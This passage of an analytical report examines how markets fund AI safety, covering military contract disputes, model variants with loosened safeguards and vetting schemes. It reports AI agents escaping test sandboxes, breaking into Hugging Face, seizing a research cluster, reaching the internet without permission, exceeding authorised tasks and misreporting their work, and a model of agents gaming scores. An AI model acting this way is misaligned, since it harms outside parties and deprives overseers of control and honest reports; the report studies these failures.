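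If a model wrongly identifies one target in a hundred and a human reviewer catches nine of every ten mistakes, then among 1,000 targets the force would strike one by mistake with the reviewer and ten without. The reviewer also slows every strike, so a commander under attack might want to remove this step, but the model's error rate has to fall first.

The limit on surveillance has less to do with reliability. An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers, but analysts once lacked the time to combine it into a profile of every citizen. A language model can do this without any change in the law. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up, and a company that believes this has a reason not to rely on legality alone.

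Anthropic also claimed no control over individual operations. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology during one operation, which media reports in the record identify as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

Both sides' arguments have a weakness. Anthropic's reliability argument no longer holds once a model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon has more experience than any AI developer in judging whether a weapon works. The commanders' argument is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic offered to make that switch easier. But it doesn't justify making a cloud company with a military contract stop selling Claude to a bank.

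### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and published some of the wording. The contract allows OpenAI's system to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March that forbids deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

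The amended wording comes close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, but it leaves the department in charge of the limits on weapons. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so if a future secretary relaxed it, OpenAI's contractual limit would relax too. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same unless Anthropic chose to change it.

OpenAI says that it also relies on technical control. Its models run in the cloud rather than on weapons, its own safeguards stay in place, and its security-cleared staff remain involved. If this works as described, OpenAI has more practical power to stop a particular use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work because they cannot see the full contract or the classified network.

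Other developers appear to have conceded more. xAI had already accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified work, according to press reports in February. In April the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, so the statement offers little protection.

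### What the Pentagon pays for and what it pays to remove

The Pentagon spends heavily on security and robustness. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months for a clearance, cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work, and pays for tests of each new model. Some of this work also benefits other customers. If a developer trains its base model to ignore instructions an enemy has hidden in a captured document, the model should also be harder to trick with a fraudulent letter to a bank. Developers who want military contracts already have a strong reason to do this work, so outside researchers will probably change little by repeating it.

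The department sees a supplier's limits as a drawback. To avoid them, it ordered the removal of a model that Hegseth had praised and that it still depended on. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael again called the company a supply-chain risk and said that its terms ruled out weapons development. RedState, however, reports that Anthropic has permitted weapons development but not lethal autonomous weapons.

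Anthropic could keep its limits because it had other customers. A company that sold mainly to armed forces would have had to abandon its policy or go out of business. Military demand is therefore likely to favour developers with few objections, unless those that do object are too useful to replace or large enough to withstand pressure.

The two limits protect Americans whom an agency might watch and anyone a weapon might strike by mistake. These people are not parties to any of the contracts, and a new secretary can rewrite the department's own rules. Congress could protect them more firmly by writing either limit into law, because every contract for "all lawful uses" would then include that limit, whichever developer had signed it.

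## Different safeguards for different customers

Before its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, Anthropic had already trained the model at issue, Claude Gov, to refuse less than the model that a bank or a subscriber uses. Claude Gov is a model variant, a version that some customers get with different training, safeguards or access. Developers also offer configurable safeguards, which customers can loosen, tighten or switch off within limits. The table lists the main arrangements that developers offered or announced in 2025 and 2026.

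| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What changes | Who monitors use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | US agencies that work on classified networks | Training | The agency |
| Claude Fable and Claude Mythos | Paying customers for Fable, vetted ones for Mythos | Filters around one trained model | Anthropic, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Vetted security professionals | Filters, plus training in the specialised models | OpenAI |
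| Adjustable filters from Google and Microsoft | Most customers, though Microsoft must approve full removal | The point at which a filter blocks | The cloud company and the deployer |
| Adult-content settings | Users who pass an age check | Sexual content | The developer |
| Ranked instructions | Any deployer | The model's default behaviour | Mostly the deployer |

### A separate model for classified work

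Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 and said it had built the models using feedback from government customers. The models refuse less often when handling classified information, and they are better at reading intelligence documents and languages important to national security. An ordinary model might treat a document marked secret as a leak, even when the user is an analyst cleared to read it. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its others, but it has not said how far refusals fell.

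Contract terms can also differ between customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected government bodies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but keeps the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking. Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by considering their legal powers, their safeguards against mistakes and how much independent oversight they face. The published exceptions apply only to models at level 2 of its risk scale. But the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations, so the public page does not reliably show what a particular agency may do.

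Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude Gov, so only the Pentagon, which wanted fewer refusals, can notice misuse.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the same trained model. Fable has extra filter models, called classifiers, that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the hacking classifiers to a small group of security teams. According to Anthropic, Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when testers did not try to evade the classifiers.

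Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal so that it could release Fable sooner. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but the rate varied widely between customers. A novelist might never have triggered one, while a biologist would have got answers from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable to most questions about work.

Mythos began with far fewer users. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first offered a Mythos model, started in April with about 50 organisations and then expanded to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). On June 12, three days after the launch, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw both models over national security risks, which is why GitHub's customers lost Fable so abruptly. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 "trusted"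 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The public was still waiting for Fable, the more protected version.

### Vetting security professionals

A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may ask a model for the same thing, so developers try to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access lets organisations run authorised break-in tests and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), with no more than 75 people in each organisation. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 people,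 and the US government takes part in every review.

Some bans apply in every tier, including those on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Approved organisations may work only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also described a more cautious approach to applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

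OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters around some general models for defensive work, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for organisations and adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for hacking tasks. Approved customers must still turn on the looser settings, and they may not build them into products for others. OpenAI says a purchase does not guarantee approval.

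The two tiers differ greatly in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as asking for help getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, then a general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on Sol and available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters barely changed the result because the trained refusals remained, and removing those took further training. The test measured only whether the models complied. On a separate test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, partly because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

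OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026, more slowly. According to Fortune (2026), it first gave full use of the model's hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, which it declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model. By the end of November, Blue users could get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself.

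Anthropic requires approved customers to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. But an organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work in the programme. Some customers therefore have the weakest filters and the least monitoring, at least until they adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

### Settings the customer controls

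Customers can adjust most configurable safeguards without being vetted. In the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use Google's models, a deployer can set separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. According to Google's documentation, these filters are off by default for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, while protections against harms such as child abuse material always stay on. Microsoft's Azure cloud, by contrast, applies filters to OpenAI's models that block medium- and high-severity hate, sexual, violent and self-harm content by default. Customers can make these filters stricter or block only high-severity content, but must apply to Microsoft to switch them off completely.

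Google's filters act on how likely a text is to be harmful, while Microsoft's act on how severe the harm would be. Google's could therefore let through a graphic threat that they rate as only possibly harmful, and Microsoft's might let through an insult that is clearly rude but mild. Both companies monitor for abuse, but a shop that loosens a filter is usually the first to hear when its chatbot upsets somebody.

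Settings for adult content depend on knowing who is an adult. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, but the company postponed it. In January 2026, after people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children, the social network X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Payment details may help the police find offenders, but they don't protect the people in the images. The British government objected that the restriction turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. X then said that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

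The cheapest way for a deployer to adapt safeguards is to begin every conversation with a message telling the model what the product is for. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions (which it calls "developer" messages), then the user's. The company trains its models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. A drug-counselling service can therefore tell the model to discuss overdoses frankly, while a children's homework app can forbid the subject, and a child should not be able to override that.

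Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar ranking but keeps some protections for users that no deployer can remove. Claude should always tell people what it cannot help with, point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. But the model cannot check that the author of the message really runs a drug-counselling service.

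### Why a seller makes a worse version

Long before AI, economists worked out why a seller might offer several versions of a product. In *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), Mussa and Rosen studied a seller that knows its customers differ but can't tell which is which. Suppose keen customers value each unit of quality at 10 and ordinary customers at 8, the two groups are the same size, and providing quality s costs s²/2 per customer. If the seller could tell the customers apart, it would supply quality 10 to the keen ones and quality 8 to the ordinary ones.

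But a keen customer can buy the ordinary version. If that version has quality q and is priced at 8q, a keen customer would gain 2q by choosing it, so the seller can charge at most 100 − 2q for the better one. Its profit on one customer of each kind is then (100 − 2q − 50) + (8q − q²/2), which is highest when q is 6. The seller makes 68, compared with 66 if it supplied the quality of 8 that ordinary customers would have paid for. It lowers the quality of the ordinary version so that keen customers will not switch to it.

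This theory could help explain why OpenAI provides workspace audit logs to Enterprise and Edu customers but not to small firms on cheaper plans. Another possible explanation is that serving small customers costs more than it earns.

In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) described manufacturers that spend extra money to make a product worse. IBM, for example, sold a cheaper version of its laser printer that was almost identical to the standard one but had added chips that halved its speed. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this practice can benefit everyone. Suppose ten firms value a full product at 100 and a restricted one at 50, while ten hobbyists value them at 40 and 35. A seller with only the full product will charge 100, earn 1,000 and sell nothing to the hobbyists. If it also sells the restricted version for 34, it must lower the full price to 84 to keep the firms from switching.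 The firms then save 16 each, the hobbyists gain 1 each, and the seller earns 1,180 before the cost of the restricted version.

Fable resembles the slow printer, since it is Mythos with something added that makes it less capable. But IBM charged less for the slower printer, while Anthropic charges the same for both models. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Price discrimination therefore can't be the main reason for the restriction. The hobbyists are a closer parallel, because Anthropic refused to sell a Mythos-class model to the general public until it had safeguards it considered strong enough.

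### How versions add and remove protection

Safety properties complicate these theories because some customers pay to avoid them. Two invented cases show the consequences. In both, revenue means what it did in the earlier payment formula, and a second version is assumed to cost 6 to run.

The first property is a record of everything people ask an assistant. Companies would pay 20 for it, consumers would hate it enough to pay 35 less, and it costs 5. The second is a filter that blocks detailed instructions for violence. Companies that offer chatbots to the public would pay 60 for it to avoid a scandal, some consumers dislike it enough to pay 20 less, and it costs 10.

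| Developer's choice | Record of all questions | Filter on violent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 |
| One product with the property | 20 − 35 − 5 = −20 | 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 |
| Two products, one with the property | 20 − 5 − 6 = 9 | 60 − 10 − 6 = 44 |

A developer with a single product would never build the record. Adding a company version makes the record worth building, and consumers keep their privacy. A single product would, however, include the filter, which would protect everybody, including a stranger whom one of the irritated consumers wants to hurt. A developer that can run two versions gains another 14 by removing the filter for the irritated consumers.

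The developer prefers two products to one whenever a second version costs less than it would lose from customers who dislike the property. If a second version cost 25 instead of 6, the filter would go back into the shared product, but nobody would get the record. Cheap variants therefore help companies get properties they want only for themselves, but put at risk properties that other people were getting for free.

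The cost of making a version without a particular safeguard depends on where the safeguard sits in the product, and safeguards in the base model are the hardest to remove for one group of customers. A developer can turn off a filter for one account at almost no cost, but removing a trained refusal takes more training, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the developer has left dangerous biology out of the training data, selling a version that includes it would mean retraining part of the model, and perhaps all of it.

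These sums leave out harm to outsiders. If the filter had prevented 30 of such harm, splitting the product would earn the developer 14 but do 30 of harm to other people. If it had prevented only 5, the split would make people better off overall, because most of the customers who lost the filter were harmless and found it a nuisance. Any real variant should therefore be judged by whether the customers who get fewer safeguards are the ones who pose less risk.

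### What the looser versions have done for defenders

One reason to offer model variants with different safeguards is that ordinary safeguards often block legitimate work. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Exempting vetted customers from such interventions removes much of the pressure to weaken safeguards for everyone.

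Security teams seem to have made good use of the access. Participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that previously took a larger team months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that the looser model was merely a favour to large customers.

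Some evidence also supports the less flattering reading. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and Anthropic's free users can't apply to its programme. The most permissive tiers are open only to customers on enterprise plans or the API. Still, the developers do not seem to sell exemptions to anyone who can pay. An extortionist with a large budget would have to pass the same checks as a security firm. X's short-lived paywall for Grok came much closer to selling the removal of a safeguard.

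No outside rule generally governs these choices. *The Next Web* pointed out in *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* that OpenAI's risk framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. OpenAI delayed Astra on a Friday because of the model's hacking abilities, then released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, the following Monday. The decisions were compatible because GPT-5.6-Cyber was less capable, but both depended on the company's own judgment.

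### How vetting can fail

Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have security controls such as background checks, so it partly relies on their word. A small testing firm can qualify for consideration in the Red Team tier with a one-year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. Meeting these requirements would be a lot of trouble for an ordinary criminal, but a foreign intelligence service with a year to prepare could probably do it. Anthropic says meeting them does not guarantee approval.

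Stolen access is likely to be the more common problem. If each approved user has a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one person in a team of 75 does so in a year is 1 − 0.995⁷⁵, or about 31%, compared with about 12% in a team of 25. This is a good reason for Anthropic's limits on team size and for its plan to stop Defense Access customers from using long-lived API keys on December 15, 2026. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

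In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating. Vetting customers would not have helped, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

A rival may also reproduce a restricted model's capabilities without its safeguards, and without anyone's password, by training its own model on the restricted model's answers. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that techniques now used in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data such copiers collected by 90–99%. There is no independent check of that figure, and if the copying operation is very large, even 1% of the data could be useful.

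Vetting can also be so strict that it leaves defenders worse off than attackers. Some researchers say this has happened with Daybreak Blue, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In OpenAI's own test, a Blue customer got almost as many refusals on advanced requests as someone with no approval, which supports part of the complaint. But open models trail the best closed ones, and most defenders don't need to write exploits. Individual researchers who need to write them have the strongest grievance, because they can't apply for Red.

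### Fewer false alarms instead of more versions

A developer can also reduce demand for looser versions by making its standard safeguards more precise. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said some users would see about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions than before. In early testing, Fable 5.2 cut these blocks by about another 60%. If both figures applied to the same user, 100 blocked requests in June would have become 40 in September and 16 in November. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

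This kind of improvement changes the result in the second invented case. If a better filter reduced consumers' annoyance from 20 to 5, the developer would earn 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 from one shared product and 44 from two, so it would keep the filter for everybody. Outside researchers who make safeguards less irritating could therefore protect people whom a separate version would have exposed. Developers also benefit from more precise filters, so they will do some of this work without outside help.

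Precise filters and careful vetting don't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. An honest hospital security team could have passed every check and still given the June model a task that led it into someone else's computers. OpenAI trained its successor model, GPT-6 Cyber, to stay within the limits that researchers set. Customers want this because they would have to answer for any damage. It is uncertain how much the latest figures prove, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely to say it suspected a test than other recent Claude models, apart from Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying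 model.

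## The safety problems each market leaves unpaid

Security teams want agents that stay inside their sandboxes, but buyers have little reason to care about many other safety problems, so developers who look only at sales have little reason to solve them.

### Four tests

Four factors help predict whether sales will fund a safeguard: whether the buyer bears the harm, whether the buyer can tell if the safeguard works, whether people can trace the harm to the product, and whether the developer can remove the safeguard for buyers who dislike it.

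The questions about bearing and seeing the harm correspond to b and o in the payment formula. Fear of a scandal or a lawsuit can protect strangers only if the harm can be traced. If a safeguard can be stripped out, strangers can lose its benefit even when some buyers pay for it.

Wrong answers and data leaks meet these tests best. A bank loses money when its assistant misreads a contract or exposes a client's file, and it can usually work out which product was responsible. It can count mistakes itself and rely on auditors to check for leaks. No buyer wants less accuracy, so an improvement in the base model reaches everybody. But data controls are part of the service, so a developer can offer them to only some customers.

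When an agent exceeds its authority and deletes the buyer's files, the buyer is harmed and can find the deletion in a log. If the agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the buyer may never notice. Deceptive models, which misreport what they have done or behave well only when observed, also harm buyers, but the deception hides the harm. Developers have no reason to remove honesty from a model for any customer, though they may accept less of it in a model that finishes more tasks.

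Flattery and dependence harm users, who mostly can't see the harm or connect it with the chatbot. Developers can also remove candour by letting users choose the chatbot's personality.

Nearly all victims of mass-casualty misuse are outsiders to the market, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer can easily remove filters for one customer, but gaps in the training data are hard to fill. When an agency buys AI for surveillance, it benefits from the harm. The people it watches rarely find out, and the safeguard is often a contract clause that the agency can negotiate away.

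A model that behaves dangerously during training or testing has no buyers yet. When many agents cause harm together, each buyer's agent may have worked as intended, and it may be impossible to tell whose product was to blame. These two problems fail the tests almost completely, except that a developer with good records can trace what its own unreleased model did.

### Ten problems and five segments

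In the table, "paid for" means that a segment's buyers reward somebody for dealing with the problem. "Partly" means that they reward only some of what is needed, or cannot tell whether they got it. "Paid to remove" means that so many buyers prefer a product without the safeguard that including it reduces sales.

| Problem | Enterprise | Consumer | Open-weight | Civil government | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
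| Wrong answers | Paid for | Partly | Partly | Partly | Paid for |
| Data leaks | Paid for | Partly | Paid for | Paid for | Paid for |
| Agents exceeding authority | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Paid for |
| Flattery | Partly | Paid to remove | Unpaid | Partly | Partly |
| Users' dependence | Unpaid | Paid to remove | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid to remove | Unpaid | Unpaid |
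| Surveillance of other people | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid to remove |
| Deceptive models | Partly | Partly | Unpaid | Partly | Partly |
| Unsafe behaviour in training and testing | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Effects of many agents together | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |

These marks are judgements. The enterprise column draws on the sections about purchasing and banks, where companies paid for data control and mostly dealt with errors themselves. The consumer column reflects the preference for flattering assistants described in the section on engagement. The open-weight column reflects the demand for copies without refusals, and it is the least certain because developers can't see who uses their models. The civil government column follows the purchasing rules, and the military column follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon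 later accepted similar wording on surveillance from OpenAI, so it may object less to that limit than to a supplier's right to interpret it.

The table covers governments only as buyers, but they also write laws and fund tests of dangerous capabilities. Some problems marked "unpaid" get attention this way.

Developers' policies on military use fit the table. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026.

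### What company researchers study

If sales drove safety research, companies would publish most about the problems that buyers pay to solve. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24% about interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model), 13% about robustness and 11% about testing for dangerous properties. Only one paper studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so they can test remedies. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

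Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its models more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies had good reason to keep using it. Research on model organisms could hurt a company, because a developer that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may find it harder to deny negligence in court.

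Companies have less reason to fund research on interactions between agents because it is often unclear who is to blame when those interactions cause harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped briefly wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market, and no single program's maker was clearly at fault. Delaney and colleagues predicted that work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (developing kinds of AI that are fundamentally safer or easier to verify) would progress slowly without outside money.

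Interpretability research is hard to explain by sales, because customers barely notice it, yet it made up almost a quarter of the papers. Most of those came from Anthropic, whose history and values may explain its interest better than its customers do. The study also counts papers rather than money or staff, so it misses work that companies have good reasons not to publish, such as defences that attackers could learn to evade.

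*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, comparing research from five AI companies with research from six American universities. Company research concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Risks after deployment were consistently a low priority, and research on agent safety was "notably absent", even though companies were already turning to agents as products.

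*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. The share about safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3% over that period. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 73% were about interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness or red teaming. Only 45 were about multi-agent safety, 34 about scheming and deception, and five about model organisms.

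These numbers are consistent with the prediction that the neglected topics would stay neglected, but they don't prove it. They include university papers, and much safety work appears in reports or blog posts that never reach a conference. The classifier also put each paper in only one category, so an experiment with a deliberately deceptive model may have counted as deception research.

*Whose Safety? (2026)* finds that researchers have moved from understanding models towards attacking or constraining them. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The shift followed the spread of chatbots, as we would expect if products set the research agenda. But in the larger count, the biggest topic in 2020–2022 was adversarial robustness, not interpretability.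 It includes only 26 safety papers from 2020, so a few doubtful classifications could explain the disagreement.

Research on harm to users follows a pattern similar to the table's. *Brainrot (2026)* finds that papers on generative AI safety at leading conferences deal mostly with information hazards, such as leaks of private data, and much less with addiction and the loss of skills. There is weaker evidence of a similar pattern in staffing. Olson's opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

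### A break-in with no customer involved

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, which had bought nothing from OpenAI, while OpenAI's customers lost no data and their products kept working.

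OpenAI had already built safeguards for its customers that would have helped, but it tested the models with weaker protection to learn what they could do. In later tests of the same kind, it found that using the software and standing instructions from the commercial version of ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning elsewhere but had not done so in the original tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

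A developer bears some of this kind of harm itself. The agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and their activity had caused an outage in early July, so OpenAI had a reason to contain them that didn't depend on customers. Either that reason was too weak or the company misjudged the danger. One internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

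OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover May and June, when the behaviour developed.

The company then put substantial resources into the problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until August 28. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and testing where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

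On September 20, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI may not have classed this alert as severe enough for the 30-minute rule, but detection had still improved much more than response speed.

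### An alignment failure that stopped a product

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the strongest evidence that markets do pay for alignment. The company had planned to release the model in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. OpenAI found more of this deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor.

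The model had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company was struggling to balance an agent's persistence against its respect for limits. Customers want both, but training for one can easily reduce some of the other.

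These flaws would have hurt customers directly. A company whose agent uses an outside service without permission, then misreports it, may face a bill, a security breach or a dispute over events it can't reconstruct. OpenAI could foresee the complaints, so the flaws could influence its decisions before any customer detected them. Observability in the payment formula can therefore reflect what the developer expects buyers to discover eventually.

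But other motives could explain the decision. Three days before the news broke, OpenAI had reported the September 20 incident, and politicians and journalists were watching closely. Releasing a less obedient model that week would have been unwise even if no customer cared. OpenAI also had another capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to sell in the meantime, so the delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a company whose existing model was falling behind. It kept working on the underlying model, and by the end of November a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached some customers.

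The decision supports the "partly" marks for agents and deception, and perhaps a higher mark in the enterprise column. It is weaker evidence about harm to strangers, since OpenAI was dealing with behaviour its own users would encounter.

### Do buyers pay for alignment or for the part that shows?

Optimists argue that a company that lets an agent run its accounts needs the agent to be trustworthy, because it can't write a rule for every situation. Developers can't train separately for the rules of thousands of customers, so the cheapest way to satisfy them all may be to train a general tendency to stay within limits and report honestly. That tendency would also protect people other than the customers.

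*Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a formal argument that a market could serve users well even if no single model is perfectly aligned. If each developer tries to match the user's interests but misses in a random direction, independently of the others, the average of many developers' models comes close to what the user wants. With 25 models, the typical error of the average is one-fifth that of a single model.

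But the errors have to be independent, and developers train on similar text, copy each other's methods and compete on the same benchmarks. If half of the variance in their models' errors is shared, the typical error of the average stays above 0.7 times that of a single model, however many models there are.

Pessimists expect developers to improve whatever buyers notice. *Moloch's Bargain (2025)* reports experiments in which training language models to succeed with an audience, such as shoppers, voters or social media users, made them misaligned. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* predicts that companies will leave the risk of misaligned agents to society unless they have to pay for it.

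Buyers have little information to help them resist this. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents in its index had system cards written specifically for the agent. A buyer comparing the others would learn what they can do but very little about how they behave when a task goes wrong.

Pinter (2026) models part of the dispute in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. A firm gives an AI agent computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to raising its own score in other ways, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score.

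Price changes partly limit how much capacity AI agents divert. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI to combine with workers, so they want to hire fewer people. Wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable and gives the agents more reason to return to useful work.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. In the model, diversion raises the probability q of a common disaster, after which firms keep only a fraction ρ of their income. The agent therefore multiplies profit by m = 1 − q + ρq, but still counts its score at full value. If a disaster would destroy 60% of income, ρ is 0.4. A 10% chance of disaster then makes m 0.94, so the agent values the profit from useful work 6% less, and a 50% chance makes m 0.7. Each firm ignores its own small effect on q, so the economy can settle into a state where high diversion makes disaster likely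 and the expectation of disaster encourages more diversion.

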